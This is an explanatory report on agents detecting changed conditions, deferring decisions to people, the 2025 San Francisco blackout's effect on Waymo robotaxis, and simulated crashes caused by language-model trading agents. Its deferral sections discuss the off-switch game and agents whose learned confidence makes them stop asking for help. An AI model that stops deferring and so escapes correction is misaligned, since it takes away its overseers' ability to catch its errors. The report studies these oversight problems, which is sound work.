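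Watching for slower recovery works best when a system gradually loses its spare capacity. A server that can handle 100 requests a second clears a backlog of 100 in 10 seconds if 90 new ones arrive each second. If 99 arrive, it takes 100 seconds. The average response time may still look acceptable, but the slower recovery shows that little capacity is left. In an ecology experiment, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) slowly added predatory fish to a lake and found warning signs more than a year before its food web finished changing.

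Such signs may be unreliable because many emergencies don't begin with a gradual loss of stability. For example, traffic doesn't recover more slowly from small jams in the days before somebody starts a wildfire. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) found no such slowing before major stock market crashes, although prices had become more variable.

Detecting these signs also requires a lot of data. With 100 readings, an estimate of φ typically has an error of about 0.05, which is too large to distinguish 0.8 from 0.9 reliably. A server produces 100 readings in minutes, but collecting them at one a year would take a century. An agent can use slowing recovery as a reason to keep more in reserve, but should not treat the absence of slowing as a sign of safety.

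### Whether language-model agents notice changes

Recent tests suggest that many language model agents don't reliably notice changed conditions without a separate detector.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models decisions to make in simulated workplaces such as hospitals and factories. The models had to discover hidden rules by trying out cases. Partway through, without telling them, the researchers replaced one factor that mattered and reversed the effect of another. The models received scores for their decisions, so they had evidence when their results got worse.

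The best model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67 on a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is perfect. The six models that had learned something before the change scored an average of 27 points lower immediately afterwards and never fully recovered. In 36.3% of the episodes that Wang and colleagues could assess, the model described the rules identically before and after the change.

Reversals were harder to notice than replacements. Models missed only the reversal in 17.7% of episodes and only the replacement in 4.1%. Forcing the models to try more cases didn't help, and their average score fell by 2 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models chose uninformative cases, though they didn't measure this directly.

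An agent can notice a change and still carry on as before. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the software environment in which seven models worked, for example by making a folder read-only. Average success rates fell by 16.5 to 30.7 percentage points across three sets of tasks. On one set, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.20 recognized the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 78% and Grok in 47%.

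*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. The researchers planted complete solutions in the environment. In one set of tasks, agents saw the documentation for these solutions in over 90% of attempts but used them in fewer than 7%. This is weaker evidence, since an agent may have ignored a planted solution because using it looked like cheating.

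Preparing for a change is a separate skill from detecting it. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put models in charge of a simulated company for 132 months. Most failures came around months 40 to 60, when good conditions turned bad. The human player had built up more than $150 million in cash, while most of the models still had about $15 million, the amount they started with.

None of these tests involved a real emergency or included the strongest current models. Real reversals may also be harder to notice than the changes Singh and colleagues made, because a read-only folder produces an error message, while an evacuated road produces a reading that looks favorable.

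In their study, the models recovered an average of 71.7% of the lost performance on one set of tasks when the instructions described the change. This suggests that designers can run the detector as a separate program and have it send the language model a plain statement of which signal may have stopped working.

### What a detection should permit

An alarm from any of these detectors shows that something has probably changed, but not that the signal has reversed. The agent shouldn't respond by reversing its usual rule and preferring busy roads, which could have sent drivers into the jam on Sunset Boulevard.

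An agent should match its response to the strength of the evidence. At a low threshold, such as h = 5, it can check a fire map or run a safe probe, which does little harm if the alarm is false. At a higher threshold, it can stop preferring empty roads and ask a person. Closing a whole district should require evidence from outside the traffic data, because a mistaken closure could block residents' way out.

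The agent should also require outside evidence before returning to normal, because a falling S_t may mean either that the danger has passed or that the baseline has adjusted to it. When the agent resumes, it can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero. For the pair of detectors with h = 5, the textbook chapter reports that this cuts the detection delay from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average gap between false alarms shrinks only from 465 readings to 430.

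## Deciding when to hand over to a person

An agent that suspects the meaning of its signals has changed can ask a person before it acts. This usually works well when people are free to answer, but an emergency can make hundreds of agents ask at once. The agent therefore needs a rule that weighs the harm a mistake could do against the harm of waiting.

### Comparing two expected losses

An agent should defer, meaning pass the decision to somebody else, when the expected loss from acting is greater than the expected loss from deferring. C. K. Chow gave a simple version of this rule in 1970 for classifiers that can decline to answer. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a declined one cost c. If the agent's best answer is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the agent should

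defer when 1 − p > c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2. The agent answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise declines. A rough estimate of the probability is good enough unless it falls near a threshold. For example, the agent doesn't need to distinguish 0.88 from 0.96, because it would answer "yes" in both cases.

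Chow's rule charges the same amount for every deferral. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes it as the special case in which whoever takes over is always right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, take the expert's mistakes into account. When all mistakes cost the same and asking is free, their rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely as the agent to be right. With a cost for asking, the rule becomes

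defer when (agent's error rate × L) > (person's error rate × L) + c

where L is the loss from a wrong decision and c is the cost of the person's time.

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches a traffic light that has lost power. In this invented example, a wrong decision costs $1,000 on average. The car decides wrongly in 2% of such cases and a remote assistant in 0.5%, and the assistant's time costs $1. The expected loss is $20 if the car acts alone and $6 if it asks and gets an answer at once, so asking saves $14. If the assistant were wrong in 1.9% of cases, asking would save nothing.

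In learned deferral, a program uses records of an expert's past decisions to learn which cases to pass to that expert. Mozannar and Sontag recommend training the part that decides cases together with the part that chooses who decides. In their example, the expert is perfect on one group of cases, so a simple classifier does best by concentrating on the other group. If it were first trained on all cases, it might do badly on both groups. But records from normal times show only how accurate the expert was with working phones and enough time to think, so they may be a poor guide to the same expert's accuracy in a blackout.

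### Whether agents know when to ask

To apply the rule, an agent must estimate its own chance of error, and a language model's confidence can be a poor guide. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. The score was informative on two sets of mathematics problems but nearly useless on a set of medical questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A system that treated full agreement as certainty would never pass those questions to a person.

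Saketos and colleagues then simulated systems that learn from an expert's answers how accurate they are at each confidence score. Such a system gets feedback only on the questions it defers, so if it overestimates its accuracy early on, it may stop deferring and never get the feedback that would correct the estimate. Their method avoids this by assuming a low accuracy until it has enough expert answers. On the medical questions, a system that relied on the raw score had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method.

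The expert in these simulations was always right, and the mix of questions never changed. Both conditions could fail in an emergency. A navigation agent that learned over ordinary weeks not to ask about empty roads would not ask on the day of a fire, so the expert would not correct it.

There is less evidence from agents in everyday use. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey questioned seven self-driving vehicle companies about their remote staff. None disclosed how often those staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The security agents in the alarm tests often failed to ask an analyst when their searches found nothing.

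### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines why an agent would let a person stop it. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is uncertain how much the action is worth to them. This value, U, is negative if the action is harmful, and switching off is worth 0.

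A rational person who knows U allows the action when it is positive and stops it when it is negative. The robot's choices are then worth

act: E[U]

switch off: 0

wait: E[max(U, 0)]

where E means the average over what the robot believes U might be. Waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −30. Acting is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average, but waiting is worth 8 because the person blocks the harmful case. A robot that was certain U was positive would gain nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend making machines suitably uncertain about their objectives.

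The robot in the game is unsure what the person wants. An agent near a wildfire usually knows that the driver wants to arrive safely, but it doesn't know where the fire is. The same calculation applies if the person knows where the fire is.

An emergency can also impair the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. In the numerical example, if the person chooses wrongly with probability e, the value of waiting falls to 8 − 14e. Asking is still better than acting until e passes 43%, so an agent shouldn't stop asking just because people are tired or rushed.

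The game also assumes that asking carries no penalty and that somebody always answers. If each minute of waiting reduces the payoff by 0.2 in the same example, a half-hour wait cancels the gain of 6.

The person may also lack information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, analyse a version in which the person and the AI each see part of the situation. If the person sees nothing that the AI lacks, the AI loses nothing by never asking. In one of their examples, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on either an old or a new operating system. The person knows which system the computer has, and the assistant knows which system the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

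| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | +5 |

The value of asking depends partly on what the assistant can tell the person. If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, the person should approve only on the new system, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to 1.75. If it could tell the person which code it had, the person would approve only the two good combinations, and the average would be 2.

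### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, including some on routes used by Waymo's driverless taxis.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm that it can go and waits for their answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and that they worked in smaller outages. During the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them.

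The times below come from filings with the state's utility regulator by Waymo (2026) and the city's transport agency, SFMTA (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026). The mayor's text message appears in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
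| 5:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car then blocks |
| 5:28 | City staff call Waymo's emergency hotline about the ambulance |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call about a car that is keeping firefighters from a fire near Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the same fire |
| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about the fire |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again about the ambulance |
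| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about stalled cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. The true number was probably higher because, according to SFMTA, staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork.

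Accounts differ on how many cars stalled. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis and at least 63 manual retrievals. The first figure seems to count stops rather than cars. Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, about two per car. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. These figures don't show how long the cars blocked traffic, which matters more to an ambulance crew than the number of cars.

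The shortage of staff may not have been the only cause of the delays. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and the cars need a connection to ask for help. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* attributed some delays to local connectivity. More staff would have shortened the queue but wouldn't have helped cars that had lost their connection. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, including poor queue management and cars that rejected the advice they received. Waymo hasn't published how much each of these contributed.

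#### What Waymo changed and what officials criticized

Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can now also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologized and described better training for hotline staff, a system for ranking problems by urgency, and improved staffing for major incidents.

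KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, objected to first responders becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo's representatives couldn't say how many extra staff the company had hired and wouldn't commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages to the cars' software. Supervisor Myrna Melgar judged the company's support adequate for ordinary days but not for disasters. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

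Two outside experts, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, argued that larger fleets should face extra permit requirements to show they can handle large-scale failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also wanted companies to have backup remote staff.

Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require autonomous vehicle companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and, when officials close an emergency zone, to direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. These requirements address the worst failures on the city's side. But California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which summarizes the rules, mentions no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer to its own request, and those waits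 contributed to the congestion.

Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Marking a region as blacked out doesn't help with a flood, so a company that fixes only the problems from its last emergency may be unprepared for a different kind.

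### When the queue changes the right choice

*Deferral capacity* is the number of deferred decisions that people can answer in a given time. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). One assistant for every 43 cars may be plenty when the cars need help at different times.

Suppose a fleet normally sends 10 requests a minute and its staff can answer 40. If the requests are independent, hardly any minute brings more than 20, so cars almost never wait. A blackout makes the cars ask at the same time. If requests jump to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after t minutes

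requests waiting = 60t

wait for a new request = 60t ÷ 40 = 1.5t minutes

After half an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting. Staff need 45 minutes to clear them even if no more arrive, so a new request will take that long to reach the front.

The decision rule therefore needs a waiting cost. If each minute costs w and the wait is T minutes, the agent should

defer when (agent's error rate × L) > (person's error rate × L) + c + wT

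In the taxi example, the expected loss is $20 if the agent acts and $6 plus the cost of waiting if it asks. The next table assumes that each minute of waiting costs $1.

| Minutes into the surge | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request | Loss from asking | Loss from acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | $6 | $20 | Ask |
| 5 | 300 | 7.5 minutes | $13.50 | $20 | Ask |
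| 10 | 600 | 15 minutes | $21 | $20 | Act |
| 30 | 1,800 | 45 minutes | $51 | $20 | Act |

The right choice changes when the wait reaches 14 minutes, a little over nine minutes into the surge. If the stopped car is blocking a junction and each minute costs $5, it changes less than two minutes into the surge.

However, the emergency may also make the car more likely to be wrong. If its error rate rises from 2% to 10%, then acting costs $100 on average. Waiting 45 minutes at $1 a minute costs $45, so it is still better to wait. An agent that suspects a reversal is usually in this position, so a slow answer alone doesn't justify trusting the doubtful signal. A fallback action, such as parking out of the way, may be better than either choice.

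#### The cost to everyone else in the queue

A car that compares only its own losses will ask for help too often, because its request also delays later requests. If staff answer 40 requests a minute in order of arrival, a request sent at the start of a half-hour surge delays about 3,000 later ones by 1.5 seconds each. This adds 75 minutes of waiting, which costs $75, to save one car $14. Cars should therefore start limiting their requests as soon as they detect that a long surge has begun, even if the queue is still short.

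Saketos and colleagues include this effect in what they call the marginal cost of deferral, and prove that the best policy defers only when the expected cost of an error exceeds this marginal cost. As the queue grows, the agent should require a higher chance of error before it defers. In their simulations, methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse when the expert couldn't keep up.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a similar rule for social media. Facebook reported having about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. The program uses the number of similar posts already waiting to estimate the delay that adding another would cause. It sends a post to a reviewer only if the harm that review is expected to prevent outweighs that delay.

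Real queues can grow faster than this model predicts. Stalled cars block other cars, which may then request help too. An answer that arrives after 45 minutes may also be out of date, so the car has to send another request.

### When an answer doesn't help

#### The person relies on the same signal

A second opinion adds little if it relies on the same misleading reading, as happened when the operators at Three Mile Island watched the water level. In the taxi example, if the assistant sees only the car's camera feeds and makes the same mistakes as the car, asking costs $21, not counting the cost of any wait, while acting costs $20.

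At the San Francisco hearing, supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned Waymo's reliance on remote staff in the Philippines to assess conditions in the city. A Waymo director replied that the staff's location had made no difference during the blackout. The information staff have probably matters more than where they are. Someone abroad with a current list of road closures may be more useful than someone two streets away who sees only the car's video.

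The person can also make a new mistake. Waymo's cars can reject advice from remote staff, and all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But his office reports that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on these claims.

#### The person approves without checking

If the car's proposals are right 98% of the time, an assistant who approves every one without looking will be right just as often. Because the mistakes are rare, the assistant may not notice the harm for weeks.

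Suppose the assistant approves a share r of requests without looking and checks the rest properly. If there is no wait, the expected loss from asking is 20r + 5(1 − r) + 1 dollars, so asking stops saving money once r passes about 93%. Even when r is much lower, each unchecked approval may enter the records as confirmation that the car was right. A system that uses those records to learn when to ask will then ask less often.

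Staff can detect habitual approval by occasionally inserting a proposal they know to be wrong, much like the test attacks for AI triage. Asking the person to choose between two routes instead of approving one may also help, since they can't answer that with an automatic "yes".

#### Silence counts as consent

Some systems act unless a person objects within a time limit. This works only if somebody is there to object. Suppose 2% of proposals are bad on a normal day, a reviewer is present 99% of the time, and a reviewer who is present objects to every bad proposal. Then only about 1 in 4,900 proposals that receive no objection is bad. In an emergency, suppose 20% of proposals are bad and a reviewer is present only 30% of the time. Then about 1 in 7 proposals that receive no objection is bad.

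The system should record "no answer" separately from "approved" so that it doesn't treat silence as permission. Waymo's cars avoided this mistake by waiting for permission, but some of them were stopped in the road while they waited.

### Designing the handover

#### What the message should contain

Garber and colleagues show that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the person can safely make the whole decision. But a busy person can't read everything, so the AI should send a short message with whatever could change the decision, as in this example for a delivery van near a possible fire.

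| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision | Should van 12 take the canyon road or the boulevard? |
| Reason for asking | Canyon traffic is 95% below normal for 5 p.m., which could mean an evacuation |
| What the agent doesn't know | The latest fire map is 50 minutes old |
| Cost of each option | The canyon takes 24 minutes and the boulevard 55 |
| Time limit and default | The van reaches the turn at 5:04 and will take the boulevard if nobody answers |

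The person can see how old the fire map is, and so knows to check another source, such as the fire service, before choosing. Because the default is stated, nobody has to guess what will happen if the person doesn't reply. This layout is based on the failures described above, not on an experiment, so designers should test whether their own staff make better decisions with it.

#### Which requests to answer first

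Answering in order of arrival would leave an ambulance behind 1,800 routine questions. A better order ranks each request by

priority = cost of each minute's wait ÷ minutes needed to answer

A car blocking an ambulance might cost $50 a minute and take five minutes to move, which gives it a priority of 10 (50 divided by 5). A car at a dark signal on a quiet street might cost $1 a minute and need half a minute, for a priority of 2. A car that has parked safely might cost 10 cents a minute and need one minute, for a priority of 0.1.

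Any estimate of the harm from waiting should include the effect on other vehicles that a car is blocking. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately would miss this. First responders also need a separate line with its own staff, because a fire crew's call may be the first sign that a car the system has classified as safely parked is in the way.

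Ranking requests doesn't add capacity, so low-priority requests may never receive an answer during a long surge. The system should tell the affected cars early, so that they can take their fallback action instead of waiting.

#### Answering many requests with one decision

Suppose 80% of the requests in the earlier surge are about dark signals. If staff decide once how cars should handle those signals, they settle 1,440 of the 1,800 waiting requests and cut new ones from 100 a minute to 20. They can then clear the other 360 in 18 minutes. Without that decision, they would have to work two and a half times as fast to stop the queue from growing.

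When staff answer requests from many cars with a single decision, a mistake affects every car that follows that decision. During the blackout, police directed traffic at some junctions, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop could have been wrong. The decision should therefore state the area it covers, when it expires and which cases still need an individual answer, such as a junction with a police officer. Staff should also check a sample of the requests before deciding, in case similar questions have different causes.

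Staff can treat the surge itself as a sign that they need a shared decision. If a fleet normally sends 10 independent requests a minute, an alert set at 30 would almost never be a false alarm, and it would go off within the first minute of a jump to 100. In San Francisco, Waymo had detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, five hours before the requests surged, so its staff could have prepared a shared decision before the queue formed.

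## Choosing what the agent does when nobody can answer in time

A shared decision clears a queue only if somebody is free to make it. Until somebody is, each agent needs a fallback action that it can take without an answer and without relying on the doubtful signal. Designers have to choose this action in advance, because in an emergency the agent's own judgement may depend on the signal that has failed.

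### Five fallback actions and three questions

An agent can continue under tighter limits, slow down, hold its position, stop, or reverse what it has already done. Holding and stopping are easy to confuse. A trading agent that holds keeps its shares and places no new orders for a while, then resumes by itself, whereas one that stops stays out of the market until a person restarts it. Similarly, a car that holds waits at the kerb, ready to move, while one that stops shuts down where it is.

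Designers can compare these actions by asking whether the agent can undo each one, what harm it would cause if the alarm was false, and what would happen if every similar agent took it at once.

| Fallback action | Can the agent undo it? | If the alarm was false | If every similar agent does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue under tighter limits | Not the trades or trips it completes | Slightly less profit or a longer trip | All may repeat the same small mistake |
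| Slow down | Yes | A delay | Spreads out sales in a market, but can jam a road |
| Hold position | Yes, unless the danger reaches it first | Missed trades or a late passenger | Safe if others can still trade or get past |
| Stop | Only with a person's help | A long wait for a restart | Can remove buyers from a market or block streets |
| Reverse earlier actions | Often not, since prices and roads change | It pays for two needless actions | Sales push the price down, and U-turns block traffic |

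A team that tests one agent at a time can answer the first two questions but not the third. One investor's sale of 300 shares barely moves a price, so testing that sale alone would make selling look harmless.

### An experiment with hundreds of trading agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied what happens when many agents face the same shock. They first measured how three language models trade: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model saw 108 market snapshots three times and replied with an order to buy, sell or hold. Each snapshot showed recent prices, any news, and a holding of 300 shares that the agent either had just bought or was losing 3% on. Across the snapshots, the price change over the previous five minutes ranged from a 6% fall to a 6% rise.

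Without news, the models behaved very differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and its holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for one stock with a true value of $100 a share. Each agent held 300 shares and followed the probabilities measured for one model. It made a decision every 240 seconds, because the most widely used open-source trading system they tested took at least that long to make one. An agent that sold did so in a single order for all its shares, as the models had. Simulated value traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, taking 80 shares a second for each dollar below that value.

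In the main stress test, a large seller outside the group of agents started a crash by selling 220,000 shares in five minutes, which by itself lowered the price by 9.2%. When 400 agents followed DeepSeek's decisions, the price fell 17.3%. These agents sold two thirds of their investors' shares at least 5% below the true value, leaving those investors 6.9% worse off than if they had kept their shares. With Gemini's decisions the price fell 10.8%, and with Luna's the fall stayed at 9.2%.

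#### Why faster agents made the crash worse

The market's design makes these results fairly easy to reproduce by hand. The price stops falling when value traders buy as fast as everyone else sells, so

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

The outside seller sold about 733 shares a second, which gives a price fall of $9.17. If 400 agents also sell 300 shares each within one 240-second decision cycle, they add 500 shares a second and the fall becomes $15.42. The next table compares this rough estimate with Wang and Saxena's results for DeepSeek's decisions.

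| Agents | Seconds between decisions | Estimated fall | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not applicable | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 200 | 240 | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| 400 | 240 | 15.4% | 17.3% |
| 800 | 240 | 21.7% | 23.7% |
| 400 | 120 | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| 400 | 60 | 34.2% | 35.9% |

The estimate is slightly low, probably because it ignores how the simulated market becomes more sensitive to each sale as prices swing. But it explains why agents that decided every 60 seconds doubled the depth of the crash. They had the same number of shares to sell and sold them in a quarter of the time.

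Slowing down therefore helps, but not enough. The fall was 13.2% when each agent split its sale into two orders spread over a cycle, 11.2% when each used four orders, and 13.3% when agents decided at different intervals, from one minute to ten. All three falls are smaller than 17.3% but larger than the fall with no agents.

#### Freezing orders and limiting losses

Wang and Saxena tested two controls that work without calling the language model. The first freezes new orders for ten minutes if the price falls in one minute by more than three times its usual one-minute variation. The second caps each agent's holding at 300 shares and stops the agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, judged by the broker's prices. Either control returned the outside crash to 9.2% for all three models.

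The freeze did better in a milder test, in which a seller spread the sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes. The price fell by 2.6% without agents and by 6.7% with 400 DeepSeek agents. The freeze reduced the fall to 2.6%, while the hard limits alone reduced it to 3.3%, because they act only after an agent has lost money.

Rules for conventional trading programs already require similar controls. Wang and Saxena note that US brokers must block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and that firms in the European Union must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders. But none of the 15 academic designs for language-model traders they reviewed described a halt that works without the model. Such a halt matters because an agent that takes four minutes to reason about whether to stop will usually decide too late.

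### Why halting beat selling

Wang and Saxena also replaced the halt at a 3% loss with a stop-loss order at the same level, so that agents sold their shares instead of keeping them. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price then fell by more than half. The shocks included the two sales described above and a false news report. The other 50 were probably the runs in which Luna's agents faced only the slow sale, because a 2.6% fall is too small to trigger the order.

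The collapse follows from the size of the orders. In calm conditions, each share sold lowers the simulated price by $0.0004, so one agent's 300 shares lower it by 12 cents, which can trigger the next agent's stop-loss and continue the chain. If 400 agents sell within a few seconds, before value traders can respond, their 120,000 shares lower the price by $48. When prices swing, each sale can also lower the price by up to five times as much, which is enough to make it fall by more than half.

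Freezing new orders didn't prevent this, because the stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze. A designer who adds both controls should check which one takes priority.

To test whether halting traps investors in a share that really is losing value, Wang and Saxena lowered the true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors did 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse than if they had held. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. The investors still lost the 8%, but most could not have avoided that loss by selling after the price had dropped.

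#### The cost in calm hours

Agents' own trades can set off the freeze when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered it an average of 0.6 times, which froze trading for about six minutes. Gemini's agents traded more and triggered it 2.4 times, freezing trading for about 24 minutes. Raising the threshold from three to five times the usual variation cut these rates to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour, and the fall in each shock stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

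With both controls on, Gemini's agents traded 4.1% of their holdings an hour instead of 9.8%. The 300-share cap caused most of the drop, because agents that already held 300 shares couldn't buy more. Raising the cap to 600 returned trading to 9.8% with almost no loss of protection.

#### What the simulation leaves out

Freezing every agent turns the market back into one without agents, so going back to 9.2% is almost guaranteed. The useful finding is that a simple price rule triggered the freeze early enough for this to happen.

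The result also depends on which agents are halted. In this market the value traders never stop buying. When Wang and Saxena halved the number of value traders, the outside crash reached 18.4% with no agents at all, which is worse than the 17.3% with 400 agents and all the value traders. So if the halted agents are the ones that normally buy during a fall, halting them could do as much damage as letting the others sell.

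The market was also so thin that selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes moved the price by 2.6%, which would be unusual for a large company. With twice as many value traders, 400 agents deepened the outside crash only from 4.6% to 8.6%. The probabilities came from nine answers per market state. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers to check the results, the DeepSeek crash stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most resampled versions, but the Gemini results varied much more.

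All three models are small, fast versions, so stronger ones might trade more sensibly or agree with one another more. The experiment is better evidence about the fallback actions than about how any particular model would behave in a real crash.

### Exchange circuit breakers

Exchanges have their own fallback, the *circuit breaker*, which pauses trading after a large price move so that people can check what happened and buyers can return. US stock markets pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. A separate rule for individual shares, Limit Up-Limit Down, keeps the price of a large company's shares within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

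A moving average falls along with the price, a weakness that the section on detection also described for baselines. Suppose a share drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. Its five-minute average is then $96.80, which puts the lower limit, 5% below that, at $91.96. The share has lost 8% without reaching the limit. A limit fixed at 5% below the starting price would have stopped it at $95, after two and a half minutes.

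Wang and Saxena saw this in their simulation. After the false news report, the agents' sales arrived over about four minutes, and the exchange pause didn't start in any of 300 runs, although the price fell 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents. In the faster outside crash, the pause started about twice per run and reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, while the agents' own controls reduced it to 9.2%.

#### Whether a nearing halt speeds up selling

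Critics argue that a circuit breaker can cause the rush it is supposed to prevent. An investor who needs to sell today and sees the market approaching a halt has a reason to sell immediately. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model how it could make prices more volatile near the threshold.

The best-known case for the objection is China in January 2016. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 4 and 7 January the index hit the first limit, then hit the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, but the speed of the second fall suggests that they were also trying to sell before the rule closed the market.

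US markets behaved differently in March 2020. The 7% pause started on four days, and the index did not fall as far as 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the pauses had calmed the market without causing harm. This evidence is also inconclusive, because nobody can observe the same days without the pauses, and the exchanges were judging their own rule.

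Findings on individual shares also conflict. David Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices in Taiwan rose faster as they approached the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence of a similar acceleration near the lower limit, which matters more in a crash. David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit starts a short auction instead of stopping trading.

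The objection therefore seems strongest when a halt is long and the next threshold is close. In China, the threshold for a short pause and the threshold for ending the day's trading were only two percentage points apart, compared with six points between the first two US thresholds. A brief pause with a known end gives investors less reason to hurry.

A freeze inside an agent may avoid part of the problem, because other traders don't know exactly when it will start. But if many firms buy the same software, its threshold will soon become known. Wang and Saxena's experiment couldn't test this, because their agents followed fixed probabilities and couldn't sell early in anticipation of a freeze. Designers should at least keep the threshold out of the language model's input.

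### The Bank of England and the traders who disagree

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The Bank expressed more concern in 2026.

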